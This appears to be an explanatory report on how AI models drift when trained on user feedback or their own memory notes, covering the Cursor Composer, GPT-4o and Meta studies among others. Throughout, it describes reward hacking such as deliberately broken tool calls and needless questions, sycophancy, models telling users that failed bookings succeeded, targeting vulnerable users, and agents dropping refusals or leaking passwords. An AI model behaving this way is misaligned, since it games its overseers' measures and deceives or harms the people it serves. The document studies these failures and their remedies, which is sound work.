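Speed matters because the update rule is only valid for data that the current model produced. Suppose an old checkpoint offered a certain kind of edit too freely, and users kept only 20% of those edits. One update makes the model more selective, and users now keep 60%. Training on the old records would still push the model to offer fewer, because they come from before it became more selective. Jackson and colleagues say that training on old data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

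Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates. The first two measures are the kind of user reaction the training rewards, so the test is good evidence that retraining improves the reactions it targets. It is weaker evidence about faults that users overlook, such as a security hole in code they keep.

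Other companies have described similar methods. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, writes that production feedback "directly drives iterations on the training runs". Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), a short product notice, says the model updates weekly based on how people use it, though Elon Musk described this as less than full retraining. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company trained its next model, Grok 4.5, alongside Cursor.

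### How Composer avoided bad scores

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer, both caused by flaws in how Cursor scored attempts.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If it has a 30% chance of success, and success earns +1 and failure −1, a proper attempt averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, whereas a discarded one counts as 0. Breaking the call is therefore better on any task with less than an even chance of success. Training made proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls became more likely even though they earned no reward.

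Composer's recorded success rate can rise even as it completes fewer tasks. If it receives 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 30% chance, it completes 60 of the 100 on average. If it then makes broken tool calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 45, but Cursor's records include only the 50 easy tasks, so the success rate appears to rise from 60% to 90%.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1, so a proper attempt is better however small its chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

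They describe how they noticed that Composer was asking too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. With the same rewards as before, an edit with a 45% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.1, while a question gets 0.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But a user who asked Composer for a change and got a question still doesn't have the change. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions, since some requests are ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more. Without a fix, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. It hasn't published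 the new formula. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 per question would be enough to make Composer edit whenever its chance of being right was above 40%.

A gradual decline like this is easy to miss if each release only has to match the one before. If the edit rate fell by 0.5% with every checkpoint, no single comparison would look alarming, but after a week of five-hour cycles it would be about 15% lower. A chart of the whole period makes the decline obvious.

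Longer tasks are harder to score because Composer may make hundreds of tool calls before the user judges the result, so one bad call hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to correct individual mistakes. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of available tools, and sees how the model's next words would change. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint.

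### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

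OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

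Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average, which is the flattering one when thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

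Two changes that each shift 0.2 of the weight towards users' ratings are harmless when the company tests them separately, but together they make training favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their specific complaints were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

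The New York Times later gave a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had made daily and weekly return rates its main measures of success, and the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned against the new version. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the same report, says the company overruled that team.

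OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a release even if the A/B test results looked good, that hands-on testing would count for more, and that some updates would go to volunteers first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

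Optimizing for long-term satisfaction helps against flattery if people come to regret it, but less if they go on enjoying it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not judge success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. According to the New York Times, return rates had favoured the sycophantic version. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) put the number still using GPT-4o every day at about 100,000, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users.

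### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated coding task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat leads to something like a bug report.

Developers can learn more from simulated training than this suggests, because they can also watch how a model reaches its answers. Cursor's monitoring tools detected Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file during simulated training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports adding a quality filter and a monitor of the model's steps to training on software tests. The share of benchmark tasks that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that it solved without cheating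 rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Some evidence also favours Cursor. The same Qwen paper calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private coding benchmark from training on their feedback. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, compares training on real user signals with training on a reward model, a second model that predicts users' reactions. In live tests, training on real signals raised watch time by 0.610%, while training on the reward model raised it by 0.537%. But watch time again measures what users do, and people can watch for longer without being better off.

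Jackson and colleagues argue that climbing the reward makes the model better, provided the reward captures what users want. A live test at Meta shows what can happen when it doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama model to earn heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

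They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

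The model had learned to say goodbye because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

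The hearts Meta was training on did not reveal this cheating, because they went up. The researchers found it by reading the responses, and they responded by keeping the weight low. The version with a weight of 0.1 showed no such repetition, though it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only about 280 more per million prompts, so almost all users gave no signal either way.

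Users can also approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users, partly because testing real users would have raised ethical problems. They took a Llama model with ordinary safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, users asked for support in harmful plans such as drug use and approved if they got it. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure.

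Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the harmful plans and told users that failed bookings had gone through. This behaviour became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of users approved of harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in the conversation about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else suitable advice.

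Averages would hide harm to a small group. Suppose 70% of conversations get a thumbs-up, and the rate among the vulnerable 2% rises from 30% to 90% when the model starts to encourage them. The overall rate rises by 1.2 percentage points (0.02 × 60), so the harmful version would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Williams and colleagues also found that the usual remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to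 catch. The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training does when some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many real people would.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. For example, a model wrote two sales pitches for a product, and training favoured the one that most of the audience preferred. After training, one model, Qwen, won 57.5% of social media contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model, Llama, trained by the same method, also won more contests on social media, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Its sales pitches misrepresented the product slightly more often after training, in 2.60% of cases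 instead of 2.28%. El and Zou checked one case with people, and the simulated approval carried over, with human judges preferring the trained model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time.

### How much flattery comes from users' reactions

If users' approval were the main source of sycophancy, training models on people's preferences should make them much more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: pre-training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and training on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

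After fine-tuning on examples but before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with the user's stated opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers a computer can check.

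This is good evidence that much sycophancy exists before anyone rewards a model for pleasing people, and that a company can't remove it just by ignoring users' ratings. But Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of preferences chosen by the developers. The GPT-4o update added a signal from live ratings, among other changes, and flattery increased sharply. The two findings are consistent if earlier training creates the habit and users' reactions can then amplify it.

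### A habit that spread through the model's own output

After OpenAI tightened its release process, its models changed in another unplanned way. Beginning with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company did not consider the rise especially alarming at the time, and use rose sharply again with GPT-5.4.

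The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI had trained it with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In an audit, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI designed the reward itself and did not take it from users' ratings, but it was wrong in much the same way as Meta's hearts, because it favoured a surface feature that happened to go with the intended quality.

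OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company also fine-tuned its models on answers that its models had generated. Some of these answers contained the word "goblin", so training on them made the word more likely in the next batch. This creates a feedback loop even if no users react to the answers.

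In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added a standing instruction that discourages the word, which changes what users see without changing the model's weights.

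## Agents that write down lessons from their own work

Some agents now write much of their own guidance, instead of relying only on standing instructions like the one OpenAI gave Codex. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them during later ones. The model's weights stay fixed, so any drift must come from the notes or from how the model uses them. Researchers can read the notes, delete them or give them to another model, which makes the causes of drift easier to study than in a retrained model.

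The usual cycle has five steps:

1. The agent stores a record of a task: the request, what it did and whether it succeeded.
2. From one or more records, the model writes a general rule, such as "check the price filter before adding an item to the basket".
3. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the records or rules from the most similar past tasks.
4. The model reads them and does the task.
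5. The agent stores a record of this task too, and the cycle starts again.

Some agents skip the second step and keep only records. Either way, the notes are choice-dependent data, because the agent's earlier actions determine what it reads later.

### Copying earlier work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that keep records but write no rules. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned the next three seconds of a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then followed one of four policies for storing its own work.

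| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that another language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was never better than storing nothing new, and on two of the three tasks it was clearly worse. Xiong and colleagues trace this to what they call *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and stores the repetition, so it may retrieve two bad examples for the next similar task.

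Storing every answer can make an agent's memory less accurate over time. Suppose an agent copies the nearest record 80% of the time, and is right whenever the record is. The other 20% of the time it works out the answer itself, with a 60% chance of being right. If all its records are correct, it succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the time. If it then stores all those answers and works from them, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.12 = 85.6% in the next batch, then to 80.5%, and eventually approaches 60%. An agent that stores only its correct answers stays at 92%. The real agents also did better with more correct examples, because a larger stock is more likely to contain a close match.

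Xiong and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from stored mistakes by comparing each version of the driving agent with one that read the correct path wherever the original had stored its own. The gap between the two kept growing when the agent stored everything or used another model's approval to decide what to store. When it stored only good results, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent was doing slightly better than the one that read correct paths.

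The strict policy depends on known right answers, which stand in for a person checking each result. Few agents in ordinary use get such checks. Approval by another model is a more realistic safeguard, but on the driving task the agent performed worse with it than when it stored nothing new.

The same problem affects deletion. Xiong and colleagues scored each record by the average result of the tasks on which the agent had retrieved it, and deleted records with low scores. When they judged results against known right answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When another language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Like an option that a learner has dropped, a deleted record can never improve its score. To reduce this risk, the method deletes a record only after the agent has used it a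 minimum number of times.

### A mistake that outlives its rule

A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong record because it applies to more tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the mistake may come back even after someone deletes the rule.

Suppose an agent that does household chores in a text-based simulation has stored the rule "search the cabinets before using the microwave". The search wastes time, but the agent usually still finishes within the 50-step limit, so its records fill up with successful runs that begin with a cabinet search. If someone deletes the rule, the next time the agent looks for what its successes have in common, it will find the cabinet search and write the rule again.

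Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*: a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, and the records of those actions lead the agent to write the same faulty rule again. They express the chance of this happening in one round of rule-writing as a product of three probabilities:

chance of storing another faulty rule = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent is working from records it made while a faulty rule was in its prompt, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores that rule. If these are 50%, 40% and 90%, their product is 18%. Deleting the original rule doesn't immediately change any of the three, because the records stay the same. Leaving out the affected records would bring q to zero, and checking each new rule before storing it would lower η. The formula covers a single round and doesn't imply that errors multiply over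 time.

The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive. Wang and colleagues traced the "parents" of each stored rule, the rules that were in the prompt when the agent made the records behind it. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could create the same pattern. The agent will retrieve rules about a difficult chore on tasks that it often fails, so a rule and its parent can both look harmful when neither is wrong. The paper also gives no group sizes for these figures.

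In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next prewritten rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It completed 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed five more tasks with the correct rules and only about one fewer with the wrong ones. The test measured only the immediate effect of the rules, so it doesn't show whether the wrong ones would have come back after deletion.

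### Writing the advice afresh for each task

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records and storing no rules. For each task, their system retrieves up to five similar records and either passes them on unchanged or has the model turn them into advice. The advice can be a pattern copied from successes, an overall plan or a set of warnings drawn from failures. The system discards the advice after the task.

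To choose among these four options, the system scores each one by its results on similar past tasks, subtracts 0.05 if writing the advice took an extra call to the model, and adds a UCB bonus for options it has seldom tried.

The main experiment used three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). It tested three models with public weights, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. For each of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on tasks it never learned from. They repeated the procedure three times. The table shows the success rates after the tenth round.

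| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout | Average of all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Records | 41.6% | 53.5% |
| Rules | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| Records, with new advice for each task | 54.7% | 59.9% |

The redesign had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations, and both exceptions involved Gemma. On ALFWorld, Gemma did slightly better with Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes a reflection after each failure (98.0% against 97.3%). On ScienceWorld, it did better when it kept both records and rules (56.3% against 54.1%). Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

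The redesign differs from the other methods in several ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that storing rules causes the harm. In a second test that isolates the effect of storage, Wang and colleagues let the same system store its advice for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the rate with no memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was already very good at these chores, it fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

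Checking the rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule, the success rate of a rules-only agent on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to the redesigned system lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. One possible reason is that a rule that suits the task it came from can still be poor advice for the next one.

Another approach is to score the rules and delete the weakest. Wang and colleagues adapted a method called AutoRefine, which scores a rule by

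score = (successes ÷ uses) × ln(1 + uses)

A rule that has worked all three times the agent used it scores 1 × ln 4 = 1.39. One that worked in 10 of 20 uses scores 0.5 × ln 21 = 1.52. Because AutoRefine deletes the lowest-scoring rules, it can delete the rule that has never failed and keep the one that fails half the time. Strong overgeneral rules in Holland's classifier systems had a similar advantage over narrower rules that were always right. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, AutoRefine did better than plain rule storage in one, equally well in one and worse in four. It also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the deletions may not be the cause.

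The redesign leaves some feedback in place. The advice still shapes what the agent does, the agent still records what it did, and later advice draws on those records.

### Rules that claim too much

Whether an agent should write rules at all seems to depend on the model. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules, designed so that models could not rely on what they already knew. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could carry experience from one attempt to the next.

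With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full records of earlier attempts worked best. Its average best score was 63.3, compared with 54.7 for an agent with no memory and between 56.1 and 62.4 for four methods that condense experience into lessons, strategies or workflows. With Claude Opus 5, keeping the full records scored 60.9, and two of the condensing methods did better, at 66.1 and 64.8.

Even the best-scoring method with Opus 5, which rewrites its own prompt after each attempt, produced rules that went well beyond the evidence. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and the method told the agent to avoid many others it had never tried, including one that would have worked. This goes further than the hot stove effect, because the agent gave up options that had no results at all. If the agent had kept only a record of the failed combination, it could still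 have tried the others.

Agents can also stop exploring without such a rule. In another run, an agent using Opus 5 failed several times in the same game, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. The best human players varied their approach more. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the average similarity between their successive action sequences was 0.54, against 0.66 for agents. When their score dropped from one attempt to the next, they set a new personal best on the following attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

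A rule can also be too literal. Half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between attempts but keep the same hidden rules. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average improvement per attempt fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points when the surroundings changed, while for Opus 5 it fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked but not why, so they kept choosing it after the dishes had changed.

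### Advice for an agent that no longer exists

A rule can also lose its value because the agent reading it has changed, even if the rule's wording and the world have not. In *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, Ye and Yu (2026) kept a pool of written rules while training the model's weights on the same tasks. Rules written early in training address the mistakes the model makes at that stage. Later the model makes different mistakes, and an old warning takes up space in the prompt or steers the model away from something it can now do.

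Ye and Yu's system keeps revising its rules. It can add, edit or merge them and raise or lower their scores, and it drops rules whose scores fall too low. Ye and Yu also tested a version that updated the rules only once, early in training, and then froze them. Its success rate on ALFWorld kept rising, but more slowly than the full system's. The full system reached 61.5%, against 57.8% for a standard method that trains the weights without rules. The comparison with the frozen version shows that old rules are less useful than current ones, but not that they became harmful, since the slower improvement could also come from the lack of new rules.

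The weights of the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't change, but their behaviour did as their records accumulated, so an early result could become a poor guide to what works now. Their system therefore gives older results slightly less weight when it chooses how to use its records. At the default setting, a result counts half as much as one from about 350 tasks later. The discount rate, like a mail filter's step size, is a compromise between settling and adapting. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, the default gave a success rate of 96.0%, compared with 88.7% when all results counted equally and 87.3% when old results were discounted five times as fast. These figures are probably noisy, because discounting ten times as fast gave a better result, 90.0%, than discounting five times as fast.

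### Refunds, ratings and refusals

In the experiments so far, bad notes mostly made agents less capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked at whether notes also make agents less safe.

In one experiment, researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B and stored each conversation along with the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. The share of unsafe responses stayed steady for a long time, then jumped at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It had inferred that refunds earn good ratings and began giving them too freely.

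The agent's conclusion may well have been true, but the standard of success was faulty, as it was with GPT-4o's thumbs ratings. Here, though, a single conversation changed the agent's behaviour without anyone having to approve a new release. The change was also abrupt, whereas Shao and colleagues saw safety decline gradually when models trained on their own data. However, the test used one simulated agent and ten requests at a time, so each request moved the rate by ten percentage points.

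To test more models, the researchers wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In these memories, some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read records in which people had responded well to reassurance, then told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, and none did without the memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and GPT-5 best. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test doesn't measure how often agents would build up such records by themselves.

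The third experiment used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and condensed its work into general strategies. The researchers then asked it to write malicious software, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Complied, and the attack counted as successful | 0.6% | 20.6% |

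In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with strategies neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack. The agent had seen no harmful requests while fixing ordinary bugs, so its strategies probably contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience. A prompt full of coding advice may also make any coding request look routine, whatever the advice contains. Comparing agents with and without strategies can't distinguish these two explanations.

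Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. In the 40 hand-written cases, a similar instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### What a newer test adds

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. They planted misleading entries among correct ones in each agent's memory. Some cases asked for advice on topics such as health or money, and others asked the agent to use tools in a workflow, such as sharing a document. Each case had three rounds of related requests, and the agent's answer went into its memory after each round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution.

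The table gives the share of unsafe responses, averaged over the nine models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

When agents gave advice without feedback, their own earlier answers didn't make them worse. Biased feedback made even the stronger models worse. GPT-5's rate in the advice cases rose from 49% to 78% with biased feedback and to 59% without it.

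In the workflow cases, agents seemed to drift even without feedback, probably because the later requests were harder to handle safely. When Xie and colleagues gave two Qwen models the same three requests without memory, the models' rates of unsafe behavior rose from about 78% in the first round to about 89% in the third, much as they had with memory. Memory did matter in the advice cases, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice 27% of the time in the first round without memory and 67% with it.

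The most effective defence was a tool that let the model correct entries in its memory, along with web search in the advice cases. In the third round of those cases, it cut GPT-5's rate from 59% to 22% without feedback and from 78% to 46% with biased feedback. But most models got worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on.

### Whether the memory changed or the mail did

Outside a laboratory, the requests an agent receives keep changing, so it is hard to tell whether its memory is making it worse. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. An email assistant worked through 1,867 messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company neared collapse. The researchers counted its violations, such as leaking private information or making promises it had no authority to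 make.

The total number of violations rose steadily, but it also rose for an assistant with no memory. A running total can't fall, and over this period the volume of mail surged and its subjects became more sensitive. The assistants with memory committed more violations than the one without, but the totals can't show whether their memories made them worse over time.

The researchers' solution has three parts. The first is a set of 40 *fixed probes*, test requests that never change and that the agent never learns from. The second is a series of read-only snapshots. The researchers reset the agent, replay the first 200 messages to build up its memory, and give it the probes without storing its answers. They then do the same with the first 400 messages, the first 600, and so on. The third is a twin agent with the same model and settings but no memory, which also answers every probe.

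A violation counts as caused by the memory only if three conditions hold: the agent with memory gives an unsafe reply, its twin without memory gives a safe one, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The third condition matters because a model's answers vary, so the twin might be safe by luck. Suppose the memory causes violations on 4 of the 40 probes after 200 messages and on 12 after 2,000. The rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. Since the probes haven't changed, a change in the mail can't explain the rise.

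In one kind of violation, a memory can create a falsehood from true records. For example, an assistant had handled two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 to an employee and the other £25,000 to a different employee. Its memory summarised them as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. In other cases, it passed one person's details to another, or used an old postal code from its memory although the current message contained the correction.

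### How fast violations rise

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight kinds of memory on the Enron mail and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. The rate of violations caused by memory usually rose as the memory grew, but the increase depended on the design. Designs that search the whole history for anything related reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams. The rate for a design that keeps only recent messages stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Designs that store summaries tended to do worse than those that store the original text. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

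The researchers chose probes on which at least one design had already failed in a trial run, so these rates are not estimates of how often ordinary requests go wrong. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

The rates are also too high because the judge, a language model that classified replies as safe or unsafe, attributed unsafe replies to memory too often. A person who checked 855 pairs of replies agreed with only 81 of the judge's 161 attributions to memory and found no cases it had missed. On the registrar's messages, the person agreed with fewer than a third of the judge's verdicts. The real rates on the invented streams could therefore be half of those reported, or less.

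Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every rate by the same amount and so can't create a rising trend. This is less certain for one type of error, in which the judge mistook a user's own data for someone else's. A longer memory is more likely to contain earlier messages from the user asking, so this mistake may become more common as the memory grows. But it accounted for 26 of the 159 disagreements between the judge and the person, so it probably can't explain the whole rise.

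To test whether the order of the messages mattered, the researchers rebuilt the memories after shuffling first blocks of 50 messages, then individual messages. In most designs the rate still rose as the memory grew, so the amount of material seems to matter more than its order. The main exception was a design that files its memories in a tree. Its rate dropped substantially when individual messages were shuffled.

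This kind of violation requires the agent to retrieve something unsuitable, so a monitor can check for the problem before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the people and details in the retrieved notes match those in the request. It caught 97.0% of the violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar's, but its published scores imply that roughly half or more of its warnings were false alarms. The response to a warning can be mild, such as answering without memory, so the main harm from a false alarm is that the answer lacks some useful context.

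### Agents with access to passwords

The last experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues used agents that work on a user's computer, with access to files, commands and passwords, and store their memory as plain text files. In a typical case, a user asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows the note and exposes a password. The researchers replaced the real passwords with unique strings and searched for them in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls, so they needed no judge to detect leaks.

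Between the note and the later request, they added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless work to the agent's memory. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, in seven combinations of model and platform. In all seven, the rate of exposed passwords rose with the amount of added work. Haiku's rate rose fastest and Opus's most slowly. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 test cases) on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw.

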